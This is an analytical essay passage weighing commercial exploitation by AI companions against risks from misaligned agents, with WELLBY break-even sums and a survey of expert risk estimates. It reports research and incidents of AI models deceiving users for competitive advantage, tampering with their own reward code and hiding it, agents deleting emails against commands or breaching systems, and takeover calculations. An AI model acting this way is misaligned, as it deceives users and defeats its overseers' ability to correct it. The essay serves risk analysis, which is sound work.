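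In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) argues that AI could cause several harms at once, and that some of them could weaken society's ability to deal with the rest. He argues this even while assuming that many governments and companies still share power, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI agent has limitless ambitions.

He describes four ways this could happen. Unemployment and inequality could lead to unrest that weakens the state. Repeated emergencies could use up money, staff and public patience. Rich people could buy private protection and lose interest in fixing public problems. And disinformation could leave people unable to agree on what the problems are.

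A small loss of capacity can matter a great deal. If disorder reduces the share of serious cyberattacks that a country stops from 90% to 80%, twice as many succeed, with no change in the attackers.

The exploitation of wants would fit Bales's fourth mechanism, though he doesn't list it among the harms. A chatbot that tells millions of users that their suspicions are correct would make it harder for them to agree. The studies of flattery and delusion described above concern individuals, so evidence for an effect that large is still missing.

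He also connects slow harms to takeover. A society in crisis might already have given AI systems much of its power, and might be too divided to recognize or respond to a takeover attempt. In the earlier example of an agent choosing between cooperation and conquest, conquest was the better choice only if its chance of success was above 75%. Disorder could raise that chance without making the agent more capable or ambitious.

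Bales claims only that this route is plausible enough to investigate. He deliberately focuses on how things could go badly, but acknowledges that harms can offset each other, for instance if a dramatic accident leads to careful regulation. Focusing on bad outcomes is a reasonable way to look for dangers, but it doesn't tell us how probable they are.

### Would people notice and stop it?

People might notice that they were losing influence and resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for describing societies that slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that the feedback loops they describe always make matters worse, whereas real societies also produce feedback that slows or reverses a trend. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight over new technology. He expects serious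 conflict over AI, possibly before the most powerful systems arrive, because people will react to the prospect of them.

This is a strong objection to treating disempowerment as the default. It is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people wouldn't coordinate. They answer that the usual means of correction would weaken at the same time, and they cite the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence governments and public attitudes. But that example also supports the objection, since many countries did eventually restrict smoking. Tobacco companies could delay opposition from doctors, voters and courts, but they couldn't make those groups unnecessary.

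So a lot depends on how fast people lose bargaining power. Suppose they take 20 years to recognize the problem and agree on a response. If their bargaining power shrinks by 5% a year, they still have 36% of it when they act, but if it shrinks by 15% a year, they have 4%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how someone can expect vigorous opposition and still expect it to fail.

Recognizing the problem might be easier than acting on it. Statisticians already track labour's share of income, and Kulveit and colleagues propose also measuring AI's share and how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. But a country that limits automation gives up some growth and may fall behind countries that don't. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), much of the work of managing gradual loss of control lies in how societies integrate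 AI and make sure that people's needs are met. Ministries and employers would have to do that work, and an AI laboratory couldn't do it for them.

AI could also help people resist. A system that served its user could explain a 900-page bill, warn her that her pension fund was letting software decide its votes, and help her find others who objected. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates of this kind as one remedy. They still don't think aligning individual systems is enough, because society could drift away from human interests even if every system did what its operator asked.

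An adviser also can't supply bargaining power that its client has lost. A brilliant negotiator can do little for a union whose members the employer no longer needs. An adviser would help much more early on, while people could still use votes and strikes to secure lasting rights or shares in AI companies. Even ownership might not last. Kulveit and colleagues mention the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution rich and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

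Here the commercial threat could do serious damage. People would need AI advisers that put their interests first, but the advisers they get may earn money from their attention. If political warnings make users close the app, a chatbot may learn to stop giving them. Nobody would have to intend this, and users might give a more cheerful chatbot higher ratings.

### Two kinds of failure, one kind of selection

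*What Failure Looks Like*, a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes a slow catastrophe and a sudden one. In the first, machine learning makes society better at getting whatever it can measure, so easily measured goals, such as profits or reported satisfaction, gradually displace harder-to-measure ones, such as people living well. In the second, training produces systems that try to expand their own influence. They behave well while good behaviour helps them, then cause a sudden breakdown.

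The halves correspond fairly closely to the two threat models. In both, people choose systems by results they can check. Anything that improves those results can survive selection, whether or not anyone would approve of it.

Better measurement would probably help more with commercial exploitation than with misaligned agents. If the companion company started measuring how users felt the next morning, and cared about the answer, its chatbot would probably improve. But an AI system that sought influence and understood its situation would have reason to do well on the new measure too, so its developer would need some way to find out why it was behaving well.

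The two threats could also happen together. A government used to judging AI systems by the numbers they produce would struggle to notice if some of them were producing good numbers to serve their own goals.

### Training models to win customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether competition for an audience makes models less honest. They had two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each task they used 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

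The model wrote two versions of each message. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini with different personalities, gave their thoughts and picked a favourite. El and Zou then trained the model on the version the majority preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what this audience would think. A different model, GPT-4o, checked the finished messages for harmful content.

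The table shows results for text feedback. Each figure in the last five rows is the percentage of messages that GPT-4o flagged.

| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales contests won against the untrained model (%) | 50.0 | 50.5 | 50.0 | 55.9 |
| Election contests won (%) | 50.0 | 53.0 | 50.0 | 54.9 |
| Social media contests won (%) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 50.0 | 52.4 |
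| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Social media: encouragement of unsafe behaviour | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Harmful content increased in nine of the ten comparisons, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as soft silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. In another, it gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78.

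The best-known result is a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, which was Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. On the same task, Llama won more contests and spread less disinformation. El and Zou also summarize the sales results as a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but the sales gain comes from the simpler training method and the increase in deception from text feedback. With text feedback, the sales gain was 5.9 percentage points. Their summary of the election results likewise combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation.

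The word "bargain" suggests that the models succeeded by being dishonest, but the results only partly support this. Qwen misrepresented products more often after training but won hardly any more sales contests than before. Llama did better on social media while becoming more accurate. Competition can make models more deceptive, but their success doesn't always come from deception.

El and Zou also showed pairs of product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. So the model's appeal carried over from simulated customers to human ones. The test didn't establish whether false claims caused this preference, and participants didn't receive the products described.

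The silicone claim fits both threat models. It might win the seller a sale at the buyer's expense, and it breaks an instruction to be truthful. A seller who meant that instruction would have grounds to complain, as would the buyer.

### From flattery to tampering

Models that learn to please people dishonestly might also learn a more general habit of cheating. Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues tested this in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), an Anthropic paper. They trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could cheat at, beginning with one that rewarded agreeing with a user's politics. Later tasks rewarded more serious cheating, such as altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. After training, they gave the model access for the first time to the code that calculated its reward.

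The model rewrote that code to raise its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730. In seven of those, it also tried to hide the change. A comparison model without this training never tampered in 100,000 trials. Retraining the model not to flatter or cheat on the earlier tasks made tampering rarer but didn't eliminate it.

This is the most direct evidence that the harms share a cause inside the model as well as in the market. But the 45 cases came from a model that had also learned to falsify records, so they don't show that flattery alone leads to tampering. Denison and colleagues designed the tasks to progress in steps, and a commercial chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings may never encounter the middle ones. An AI company that trains one model both to please users and to finish long coding tasks comes closer to the experiment's conditions, since each kind of training can reward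 its own form of cheating.

### Why companies release agents early and withdraw them late

Competition affects when companies release a model as well as what it learns. El and Zou point out that when a system harms society, the public usually bears the consequences, while the company pays only if a court finds it liable.

Suppose a new agent has a 1% chance of causing an accident that would cost society $10 billion, of which its developer would pay $1 billion. Three more months of testing would remove the danger. Testing is worth $100 million to society but only $10 million to the developer. If a rival is about to release a similar agent, waiting might cost the developer $30 million in lost customers, so the developer releases now. If the rival also had to wait, the delay might cost the developer only $5 million, and it would test.

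Customers' wants probably add to the pressure. A buyer can easily see how fast an agent finishes a job and how often it stops to ask permission, but it is much harder to see whether the agent used a password it shouldn't have. Buyers who choose what is convenient in the moment will favour agents that ask less often than they need. Companies can resist this pressure, though. A bank may pay extra for a cautious agent, and OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September despite competition from its rivals.

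A model can also be harder to withdraw once people have grown fond of it. Jedlička lists attachment and reactance, people's tendency to resist when someone takes a freedom away, among the social forces that could redirect AI's spread. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested, and some described the change as losing a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days.

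OpenAI had withdrawn the flattering April update to GPT-4o just as quickly, but users had complained about the flattery, not the withdrawal. Time may explain part of the difference, since people had used the update for three days and GPT-4o for over a year. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, sadness at parting from a warm chatbot rose mostly in the final week.

The August protests show that users' attachment to a model can reverse a commercial decision. They don't show that attachment could keep a dangerous model in service, because OpenAI was replacing an old product rather than responding to an emergency. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no customers, so OpenAI could stop the tests without upsetting anyone. It would be harder to switch off a model that millions of people talked to every night, especially if the evidence against it was a pattern in technical logs.

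A misaligned model wouldn't have to plan any of this, since a company that trained it to be lovable would already have given it defenders. A model that had the goal of staying in service would have a further reason to cultivate them. None of the agents in the 2026 breaches is known to have tried to cultivate defenders.

### Does the division itself mislead?

In his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Ngo (2024) proposed abandoning a similar division, between misuse and misalignment. He argued that once AI systems become agents, a person who wants to do harm will tell one to do it on its own, and from then on events will look much the same as if the agent had chosen the goal itself.

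The defences overlap as well. A company that monitors its models for bad behaviour can use many of the same tools to monitor its users. Checking whether a model will act against its developer in certain situations is similar to checking whether somebody has planted a hidden trigger in it. Ngo suggests thinking instead about "misaligned coalitions", groups of people and AI systems that try to seize power illegitimately. He argues that defenders usually don't need to know whether the people or the AI systems are in charge.

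He thinks the size and position of the group matter more. A misaligned model on a single server in the Bahamas is a very different problem from the same model in a large army. The same reasoning applies well to commercial exploitation. A manipulative AI companion with 500 users is a matter for their families and perhaps a court, while one with 500 million could affect an election.

The rest carries over less well. A company selling a companion app isn't usually trying to seize power, and what it does may be legal. An AI developer wants to stop both a terrorist and a rogue agent, so it can use one monitoring system against both. But a companion app company would be monitoring behaviour it profits from, so even if its software detected every time the app made a user feel guilty for leaving, its managers might choose not to stop it.

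The overlap is still useful to an independent monitor. A regulator or outside auditor with access to conversations could search the same records, with some of the same tools, for both manipulation of users and agents deceiving their developers. Sharma and colleagues' classification of 1.5 million conversations shows that large-scale searches for manipulation of users are technically possible.

### When the system does what its operator wants

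The division still matters when a system works as intended. A method that made AI systems pursue exactly their operators' goals would prevent the coding agent's break-in, but the companion company could use the same method to make a chatbot very good at keeping users subscribed for a long time.

That chatbot might be harder to resist than today's, because it would drop the needy and coercive goodbyes that put people off in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues and keep the ones that worked. Better alignment with the operator could therefore remove some of the mistakes that now protect users.

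Measures against exploitation would be just as limited against misaligned agents. A law against making users feel guilty for saying goodbye might help the lonely man sleep better, but it wouldn't stop the coding agent from taking the password.

Kasirzadeh proposes central control for the decisive route to catastrophe, with international monitoring of advanced AI and plans for emergencies. For the accumulative route, she proposes a network of bodies that watch particular sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks building up across many banks. Commercial exploitation needs something closer to the network, because the evidence is scattered among schools, clinics, consumer agencies and app companies.

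A developer could train a model to let users leave when they say goodbye, even if the companion company instructed it otherwise. This would still be technical alignment, but with a target that included the user's needs. Somebody would have to decide what those needs were, perhaps using thick models of value. The developer would also have to accept losing some customers, since a companion company that disliked the restriction could switch to a rival's model or run a freely available one on its own computers.

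## Measuring both harms on one scale

Suppose an AI company has one spare team. The team could train a companion chatbot to stop keeping users up at night, which would save a very large number of people a little sleep each. Or it could look for ways an agent might escape from a test, which might prevent a disaster, or might prevent nothing because no disaster was coming. To choose the project that prevents more harm, the company needs a unit that measures both lost sleep and death.

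### Counting in years of life

Health economists often measure harm in quality-adjusted life-years. A year in full health counts as 1, a year in a state half as good counts as 0.5, and a death counts as the loss of all the years the person would otherwise have had. This works for a stroke, but it can miss the harm to a lonely man who stops ringing his friend, because he may still be healthy.

The wellbeing-adjusted life-year, or WELLBY, comes closer to a common scale for the two harms. It uses surveys that ask people to rate their satisfaction with their lives from 0 to 10. The OECD's *The WELLBY well-being valuation method in the United Kingdom* defines a WELLBY as a one-point change in that score for one person for one year. In the Happier Lives Institute's example, a rise from 3 to 5 for half a year is worth as much as a rise from 3 to 4 for a whole year.

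To include deaths, we also have to decide which score means that living is no better than being dead. If that score is 0, a year at 7 is worth seven WELLBYs. If it is 2, the same year is worth five, so each death counts for less. With the score set at 0, a person who falls from 7 to 6.93 for a year loses 1% of that year's wellbeing, or 0.01 life-years.

Satisfaction scores can miss a loss that people have stopped noticing. A man who has come to believe he doesn't need friends may report a 7 both before and after losing them. People who live comfortably in an economy they no longer control might report an 8. Anyone who thinks these people have lost something important will need to add that loss to the total separately.

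With that limitation, the two threats need one formula each:

loss from exploitation = people affected × yearly loss per person × years

expected loss from agents = probability × people killed × years each had left

### Where the two harms break even

Suppose, purely for illustration, that exploitation costs a billion people 1% of a year's wellbeing every year for ten years. The loss is 1 billion × 0.01 × 10, or 100 million life-years. Suppose also that a misaligned agent could kill all 8.2 billion people alive, who have an average of 40 years left. That would cost 328 billion life-years. The two threats are equally bad if the probability of the catastrophe is

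100 million ÷ 328 billion ≈ 0.03%

or about 1 in 3,300 over the decade.

The answer changes if agents can't do that much damage. If the worst they could do is kill a million people, the loss would be 40 million life-years, and exploitation would be worse even if those deaths were certain. To match the harm from exploitation, a catastrophe would have to kill 2.5 million people if it were certain to happen, or 250 million if it had a 1% probability.

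The next table keeps the death of everyone as the catastrophe and varies the harm from exploitation.

| Yearly loss per person | Years it lasts | Total loss (life-years) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 10 million | 0.003% |
| 1% | 3 | 30 million | 0.009% |
| 1% | 10 | 100 million | 0.03% |
| 1% | 30 | 300 million | 0.09% |
| 5% | 10 | 500 million | 0.15% |

The rows with different time spans vary how long exploitation lasts but keep the danger from agents the same. If both threats last 30 years, the break-even probability is 0.09% over the whole period, which is still about 0.003% a year. A longer period changes the comparison only if one threat outlasts the other.

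The 1% is a generous guess. The UK government's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches* recommends a central value of £13,000 for one point of life satisfaction for a year, so a loss of 0.07 points would be worth £910. Allcott and colleagues' estimate of the loss from overusing phones and social media comes to about $80 per person per year. By this rough conversion, that is less than 0.1% of a life-year, which would put the break-even probability near the top of the table. But their estimate predates today's companion chatbots and leaves out people who would pay for everyone to leave a platform together.

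A loss of 1% would also be very hard to detect. If life-satisfaction scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, a randomized trial would need about 25,000 people to have a good chance of finding a drop of 0.07 points. Kirk and colleagues' trial of warm and cold chatbots, with about 2,000 people, could easily have missed an effect this small.

The total should also include deaths from exploitation. If exploitation caused 1,000 suicides a year among people with 50 years left to live, these deaths would add 500,000 lost life-years over the decade, or 0.5% of the total. The cases that reach the courts would therefore barely affect the result, which depends mostly on a mild loss that nobody has measured well.

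In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) multiplies the probability that AI causes human extinction by the resulting loss, counting only people who are already alive. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per person. In most of his scenarios, it is worth spending at least 1% of national income a year to reduce the risk. The exceptions are mainly scenarios where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

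If Jones's 1% is right, the expected loss is 3.3 billion life-years, 33 times the loss from exploitation in the example. But he chose 1% as a fairly conservative assumption, and it covers both people who use AI to make weapons and AI systems that act on their own, so only part of it is the risk from misaligned agents.

A comparison in money also has to use the same prices for both threats. The American figure works out at $250,000 for each of the 40 years a typical person has left, while the British figure is £91,000 for a year lived at a wellbeing of 7 out of 10. Using the American price for deaths and the British price for lost wellbeing would roughly double the weight of the deaths relative to the lost wellbeing.

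### Whether small losses add up

All these sums assume that losses to different people can be added. The classical utilitarian method counts every person equally and treats every point on the scale as equally valuable (What Works Wellbeing, 2020). By this method, a hundred people who each lose 1% of a year together lose as much as one person who loses a whole year.

Many philosophers deny that small harms to many people can add up to outweigh a grave harm to one person. In *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, Curran (2022) describes a man lying unconscious on a railway line. A bystander can stop the train and save him, but everyone on board will be very late. Most people think she should stop it however many passengers there are. One explanation is that no single person experiences the combined delay, so no one has a complaint as serious as the man's.

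Some views let smaller harms count together against a larger one only if each is serious enough to compare with it. Saving ten people from paralysis might then take priority over saving one person from death, but sparing train passengers a delay could not, however many passengers there were.

In the example, each user loses 1% of a year ten times, or about five weeks in total. Even if an agent were certain to kill a million people, exploitation would still cause the greater total loss, at 100 million life-years to 40 million. Someone who compares individual losses would instead rank agents as the greater threat, because each person killed would lose 40 years.

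The same view can also reverse the ranking the other way when the catastrophe is unlikely. At the break-even probability, each person alive faces a 0.03% chance of losing 40 years, an expected loss of four and a half days, which is much less than five weeks. If we compare people's prospects one by one, the catastrophe becomes the greater concern only when its probability passes 0.25%, about eight times the original break-even.

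Curran makes a similar argument about protecting people in the far future. She also considers a method based on how badly off the worst-off person will turn out to be, rather than on each person's prospects. This method makes a big difference when it is certain that exactly one of five people will die, because somebody then has a full claim to be saved. It makes much less difference for an unlikely global catastrophe, because there will most likely be no victim.

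How the harm is spread among users also matters. Among one billion users, an average loss of 1% could mean that everyone loses 1% of their wellbeing, or that 10 million people lose all of it and the rest lose nothing. The total is the same, but those 10 million would have claims almost as serious as those of people who die. Allcott and colleagues found that self-control problems were very unevenly distributed, so some users probably suffer serious losses even if the average is small.

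### Future people and permanent damage

Extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later from existing. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether that counts as a loss. Curran cites Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill, who suggest that, on a very conservative calculation, the expected number of future people is at least 100 trillion. If those lives count and last 70 years each, the break-even probability falls from 1 in 3,300 to about 1 in 70 million.

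Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that many such calculations greatly overstate the value of preventing extinction, partly because they ignore other dangers. For example, if those dangers have a 10% chance of ending humanity each century, the future will last only about 1,000 years on average. With a steady population of 8.2 billion, extinction would then cost about 8.2 trillion life-years, and the break-even probability would be 1 in 82,000. That is still far below the figure for living people alone, but much higher than 1 in 70 million.

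Exploitation could also last, so counting future people doesn't automatically make misaligned agents the greater threat. If exploitation permanently lowered everyone's wellbeing by 1%, that would be as bad as a 1% chance of extinction, however many people the future holds, because both losses grow with the number of people. A 1 in 1,000 chance of such a permanent loss would be as bad as a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction. People who care most about the distant future should therefore focus more on whether either harm could become permanent than on how many people it affects this year.

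Most exploitation looks easier to reverse than a takeover. If a regulator stops it after five years, half the loss in the example never happens, whereas nobody can correct a mistake that has killed everyone. Jones cites work by Acemoglu and Lensman showing that waiting to adopt a powerful technology can be the best choice if the harm it does is irreversible. That is a reason to give permanent harms extra weight, but a takeover isn't the only way they can happen. A teenager's suicide is permanent, and so would be the loss of political power that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

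### How much of the harm AI adds

Some people who lose sleep to a chatbot would have lost it anyway. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a full analysis has to subtract any harm AI prevents by displacing other causes. If television and older apps would have reduced the same billion people's wellbeing by 0.7%, AI adds only 0.3% to that loss. The loss from AI then falls to 30 million life-years, and the break-even probability to 0.009%.

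The same question arises for agents, since AI might also prevent deaths. In earlier work, Jones found that fairly large risks from AI can be worth accepting if AI also reduces mortality. But that finding is about whether to develop AI at all. A hospital could still use an AI-designed drug after developers had fixed the misaligned agent that designed it, so the drug's benefits don't make the agent's misalignment less harmful.

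### Probabilities with little evidence behind them

Someone who gives each of the five steps in the argument for catastrophe a 20% chance gets an overall probability of 0.032%, almost exactly the break-even figure. Giving each step 30% puts the result well above that figure, and 10% puts it well below. The argument ends with a permanent loss of control, rather than everyone's death, and has no deadline, so the chance that everyone dies within ten years should be lower.

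The problem remains after averaging over the uncertainty. If someone thinks there is a 3% chance that Jones's 1% is right and a 97% chance that the risk is zero, the average is 0.03%. A sceptic has to be more than 97% sure that the estimate is wrong before exploitation has the larger expected harm. This may seem like a trick, because a critic could use the same reasoning to give weight to almost any frightening number.

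Philosophers call the extreme version of this problem fanaticism. *Exceeding Expectations* takes an example from Nick Bostrom, who imagined a future with 10⁵² happy lives.

If that future has a 1% chance of being possible, cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a percentage point is worth more, in expectation, than saving everyone alive today. Anyone who strictly follows expected value could then be led to any choice by someone who invents a large enough payoff for it. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) tries to avoid this by requiring us to prefer one option to another only if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some. A tiny chance of an enormous gain may not pass that test against a modest gain that is certain.

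*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the objection doesn't apply to AI, because the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. It compares the situation to that of the *Challenger* space shuttle's engineers, who had to warn of danger without large statistical trials. Rough, contested probabilities are unavoidable in such cases, since doing nothing is also a choice.

The reply is right that we can't wait for good data, but a large claimed probability may still be wrong. A better defence is that if we count only living people, the break-even probability is 1 in 3,300, which isn't tiny. An engineer would take that risk seriously. The objection is much stronger against someone who relies on counting 100 trillion future people, because a probability of 1 in 70 million is then enough to decide the matter, and nobody can estimate a risk from AI that precisely.

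Risk aversion may also justify giving unlikely disasters more weight than expected value gives them. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* points out that rational people are normally averse to risk. If so, a 0.03% chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain death of 2.5 million people, and a risk-averse person would set the break-even probability lower.

Mengesha and colleagues suggest another response to poor evidence, which is to give no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. Estimates of catastrophe from AI agents could easily vary by more than that. Abstaining makes sense for a statistician who tracks reported harms, but a company with one spare team still has to decide what that team will work on.

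### Why incident counts can't settle it

Another approach is to count harms that have already happened. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harms and near harms from AI systems in use, and its incident numbers had reached 1,828 by mid-November 2026. It added 148 entries between May and July. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts these 148 by theme, with 11 entries for chatbots and risks such as self-harm or violence, 11 for agents and cybersecurity, and 27 for scams and impersonation.

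The 11–11 tie does not show which threat is larger. One chatbot entry concerns a man who allegedly used ChatGPT to help plan a mass shooting, which would be misuse, and the agent group includes ransomware and phishing. Other entries fit the threat models better, such as an agent that reportedly tried to delete a user's emails despite commands to stop, and a chatbot that allegedly reinforced a man's delusions before he attempted suicide.

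The totals also reflect where editors look. Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election, searched the local press and worked backwards, so Kosovo accounts for 14 of the 25 entries on political influence. He warns against using such clusters to measure how often harm occurs. The OECD's separate monitor listed about 19,000 incidents and hazards in November, roughly ten times as many. It includes dangers that haven't caused harm, and it can count one event several times if news reports appear more than four days apart.

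Mengesha and colleagues show how badly counts can mislead. They estimated how often chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when American users sought support.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
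| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

The number of entries rose sixfold, while the estimated number of harmful responses rose by about two-thirds and the share of conversations that went wrong fell by almost half. These rough estimates apply OpenAI's figures to every chatbot, and a harmful response doesn't necessarily lead to an injury. Even so, with 12 entries for 4 million conversations, almost all of this behaviour goes unrecorded.

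A harm enters a database only if someone notices it, connects it to AI, records it and reports it, and whoever runs the database then finds the report and accepts it. If each of these six steps loses half the remaining cases, only 1 in 64 gets in. The lonely man's case would probably be lost at the second step, because he would blame his tiredness on work. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, also found that slow harms such as dependency rarely produce a reportable event.

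Agents' misbehaviour goes unreported as well. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which looked for cases in posts on X, notes that confidentiality rules often prevent programmers from sharing transcripts, and that less technical users may not realize anything unusual has happened. *Whose Risks Count?* adds that databases built on media coverage overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. Nobody knows which threat's count misses more cases, so we can't correct the comparison by multiplying both counts by the same number.

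Better reporting still wouldn't directly measure the risk of catastrophe, which matters most to the break-even calculation. A decade with a 0.03% risk of catastrophe would pass without one 99.97% of the time, and its records could look the same as those of a decade with no risk. But incidents can change estimates of how likely each step towards catastrophe is. If someone raises their estimate for one of the five steps from 20% to 40% because of the attack on Hugging Face, their overall probability doubles to 0.064%, and agents become the greater threat in the example.

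## How experts, laboratories and regulators rank the two

Incident databases can't show how likely a catastrophe is, so researchers have asked experts to estimate it. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks. On average, the experts gave misaligned AI about a one in six chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody added safeguards. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th of the 24 risks for severity, but eighth when the experts chose the risks that concerned them most.

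### Three rounds of questions

The study used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. This lets them learn from each other without deferring to the most famous. The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Each expert needed two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions to qualify. Nine worked at leading AI companies.

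For each risk in their field, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once for business as usual, in which companies and governments add no further safeguards against AI risks, and once for pragmatic mitigations, in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Harm counted as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage of another kind, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

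The table gives the average chance of catastrophe for the risks most relevant here.

| Risk | Business as usual (%) | Pragmatic mitigations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5 | 12 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0 | 12 |
| Power centralization | 18.0 | 11 |
| Misalignment | about 17 | 9 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6 | 7 |
| False information | 12.8 | 5 to 10 |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | at least 5 | 5 to 10 |
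| Loss of human agency | at least 5 | 5 to 10 |

The ranges follow from two of the study's results, which are that with mitigations no risk fell below 5% and only five stayed above 10%. Those five were the first three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. Misalignment falls in the same range as overreliance and loss of agency, the two categories closest to commercial exploitation, so with mitigations it is at most about 4 points more likely than either to cause a catastrophe. That gap is small for estimates this rough. Even the average for dangerous capabilities, which 120 experts were qualified to rate, has a 95% confidence interval from 17% to 26%.

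Mitigations roughly halve the figure for misalignment. Experts may think misalignment is fairly easy to reduce, or a risk that starts high may have further to fall. Saeri and colleagues say their study design can't distinguish between these explanations. They also left the mitigations undefined, so one expert may have imagined compulsory outside testing and another a voluntary code. An expert on overreliance noticed that the shift between scenarios was about 5 points and wondered how much of it came from a preference for round numbers.

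The study's severity ranking is different because it averages the five levels, counting negligible as 1 and catastrophic as 5. The top five risks all scored between 3.44 and 3.49. They included false information but not misalignment, although experts thought misalignment was more likely to end in catastrophe.

Averaging scores in this way can give the same score to risks with very different expected harm. A risk certain to kill a few dozen people scores 3. So does a risk with an even chance of killing more than a million people or doing no harm, although its expected toll is at least 500,000 deaths. The severity ranking therefore gives little weight to rare, extreme outcomes, which are the main reason to worry about misaligned agents.

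Each expert could choose up to three of the 24 risks as top concerns, including risks outside their field. More experts chose weapons and cyberattacks (27%) than any other risk, and power centralization was second (24%). If everyone had picked three at random, each risk would have received about 12.5%, so even the top two were far from a consensus.

Saeri and colleagues suggest that overreliance did better on this question because people find risks outside their own field more striking, or because they care about harms that the severity scale misses. Some experts may also have answered a different question. One chose loss of human agency because they expected it to be neglected and thought the best chance to prevent the worst outcomes might come within five years. Those are good reasons to work on a problem now, but they don't imply that it will do much damage by 2030.

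### Exploitation has no category of its own

None of the 24 categories covers a seller that profits by acting on its users' wants at their expense. The lonely man's evenings with his chatbot would fall under overreliance, which includes emotional dependence and weakened social ties. A chatbot that confirmed his delusions would fall under false information, and one that encouraged him to harm himself under toxic content. The pleas at bedtime might count as targeted manipulation, which is in the same category as blackmail and impersonation.

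Misaligned agents also fall under several categories. Misalignment covers systems that act against their designers' or users' goals. Multi-agent risks include collusion, such as agents sharing a forbidden message board. The dangerous capabilities category includes deception and a system's ability to spread itself, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. That category also includes persuasion and manipulation, so an expert could have counted a very persuasive companion chatbot there.

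Adding the categories together doesn't fix this, because one disaster could fall into several of them. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be at least 85%. If they were mostly different descriptions of the same few disasters, the chance could be only slightly higher than the largest single figure, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask the experts for a combined probability, and they warn readers not to infer a high one from their results.

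The experts' comments also show that they had different harms in mind when rating the same category. On overreliance, one expert was thinking of lawyers who filed court papers containing material an AI system had invented, which is error rather than exploitation. Another described societies slowly losing the habit of judging things for themselves. On loss of agency, one expert gave a 10% chance of severe harm, pointing to suicides linked to using AI as a companion or therapist. Another gave a 10% chance of catastrophe from gradual disempowerment, falling to 5% with mitigations. The average for that category combines a harm that companion apps might cause with one that could happen without them.

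### A scale with no column for psychological harm

The severity scale covers ten kinds of harm: physical harm, infrastructure damage, property damage, financial loss, environmental damage, toxic content, differential treatment, civil rights, democratic norms and privacy. Saeri and colleagues wanted the scale to apply to psychological harm too, but it has no column for it. MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study, told experts to rate each risk by its most severe type of harm.

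Suicides would count as physical harm under these rules, but poor sleep and less time with friends would barely register, even if they affected a hundred million people. If the coding agent had exposed the records of two million customers, the harm would be rated severe in the privacy column, the same level as hundreds of thousands of deaths. Overreliance's low ranking is therefore weak evidence that it does little harm, because the experts had nowhere to record much of the harm it might do.

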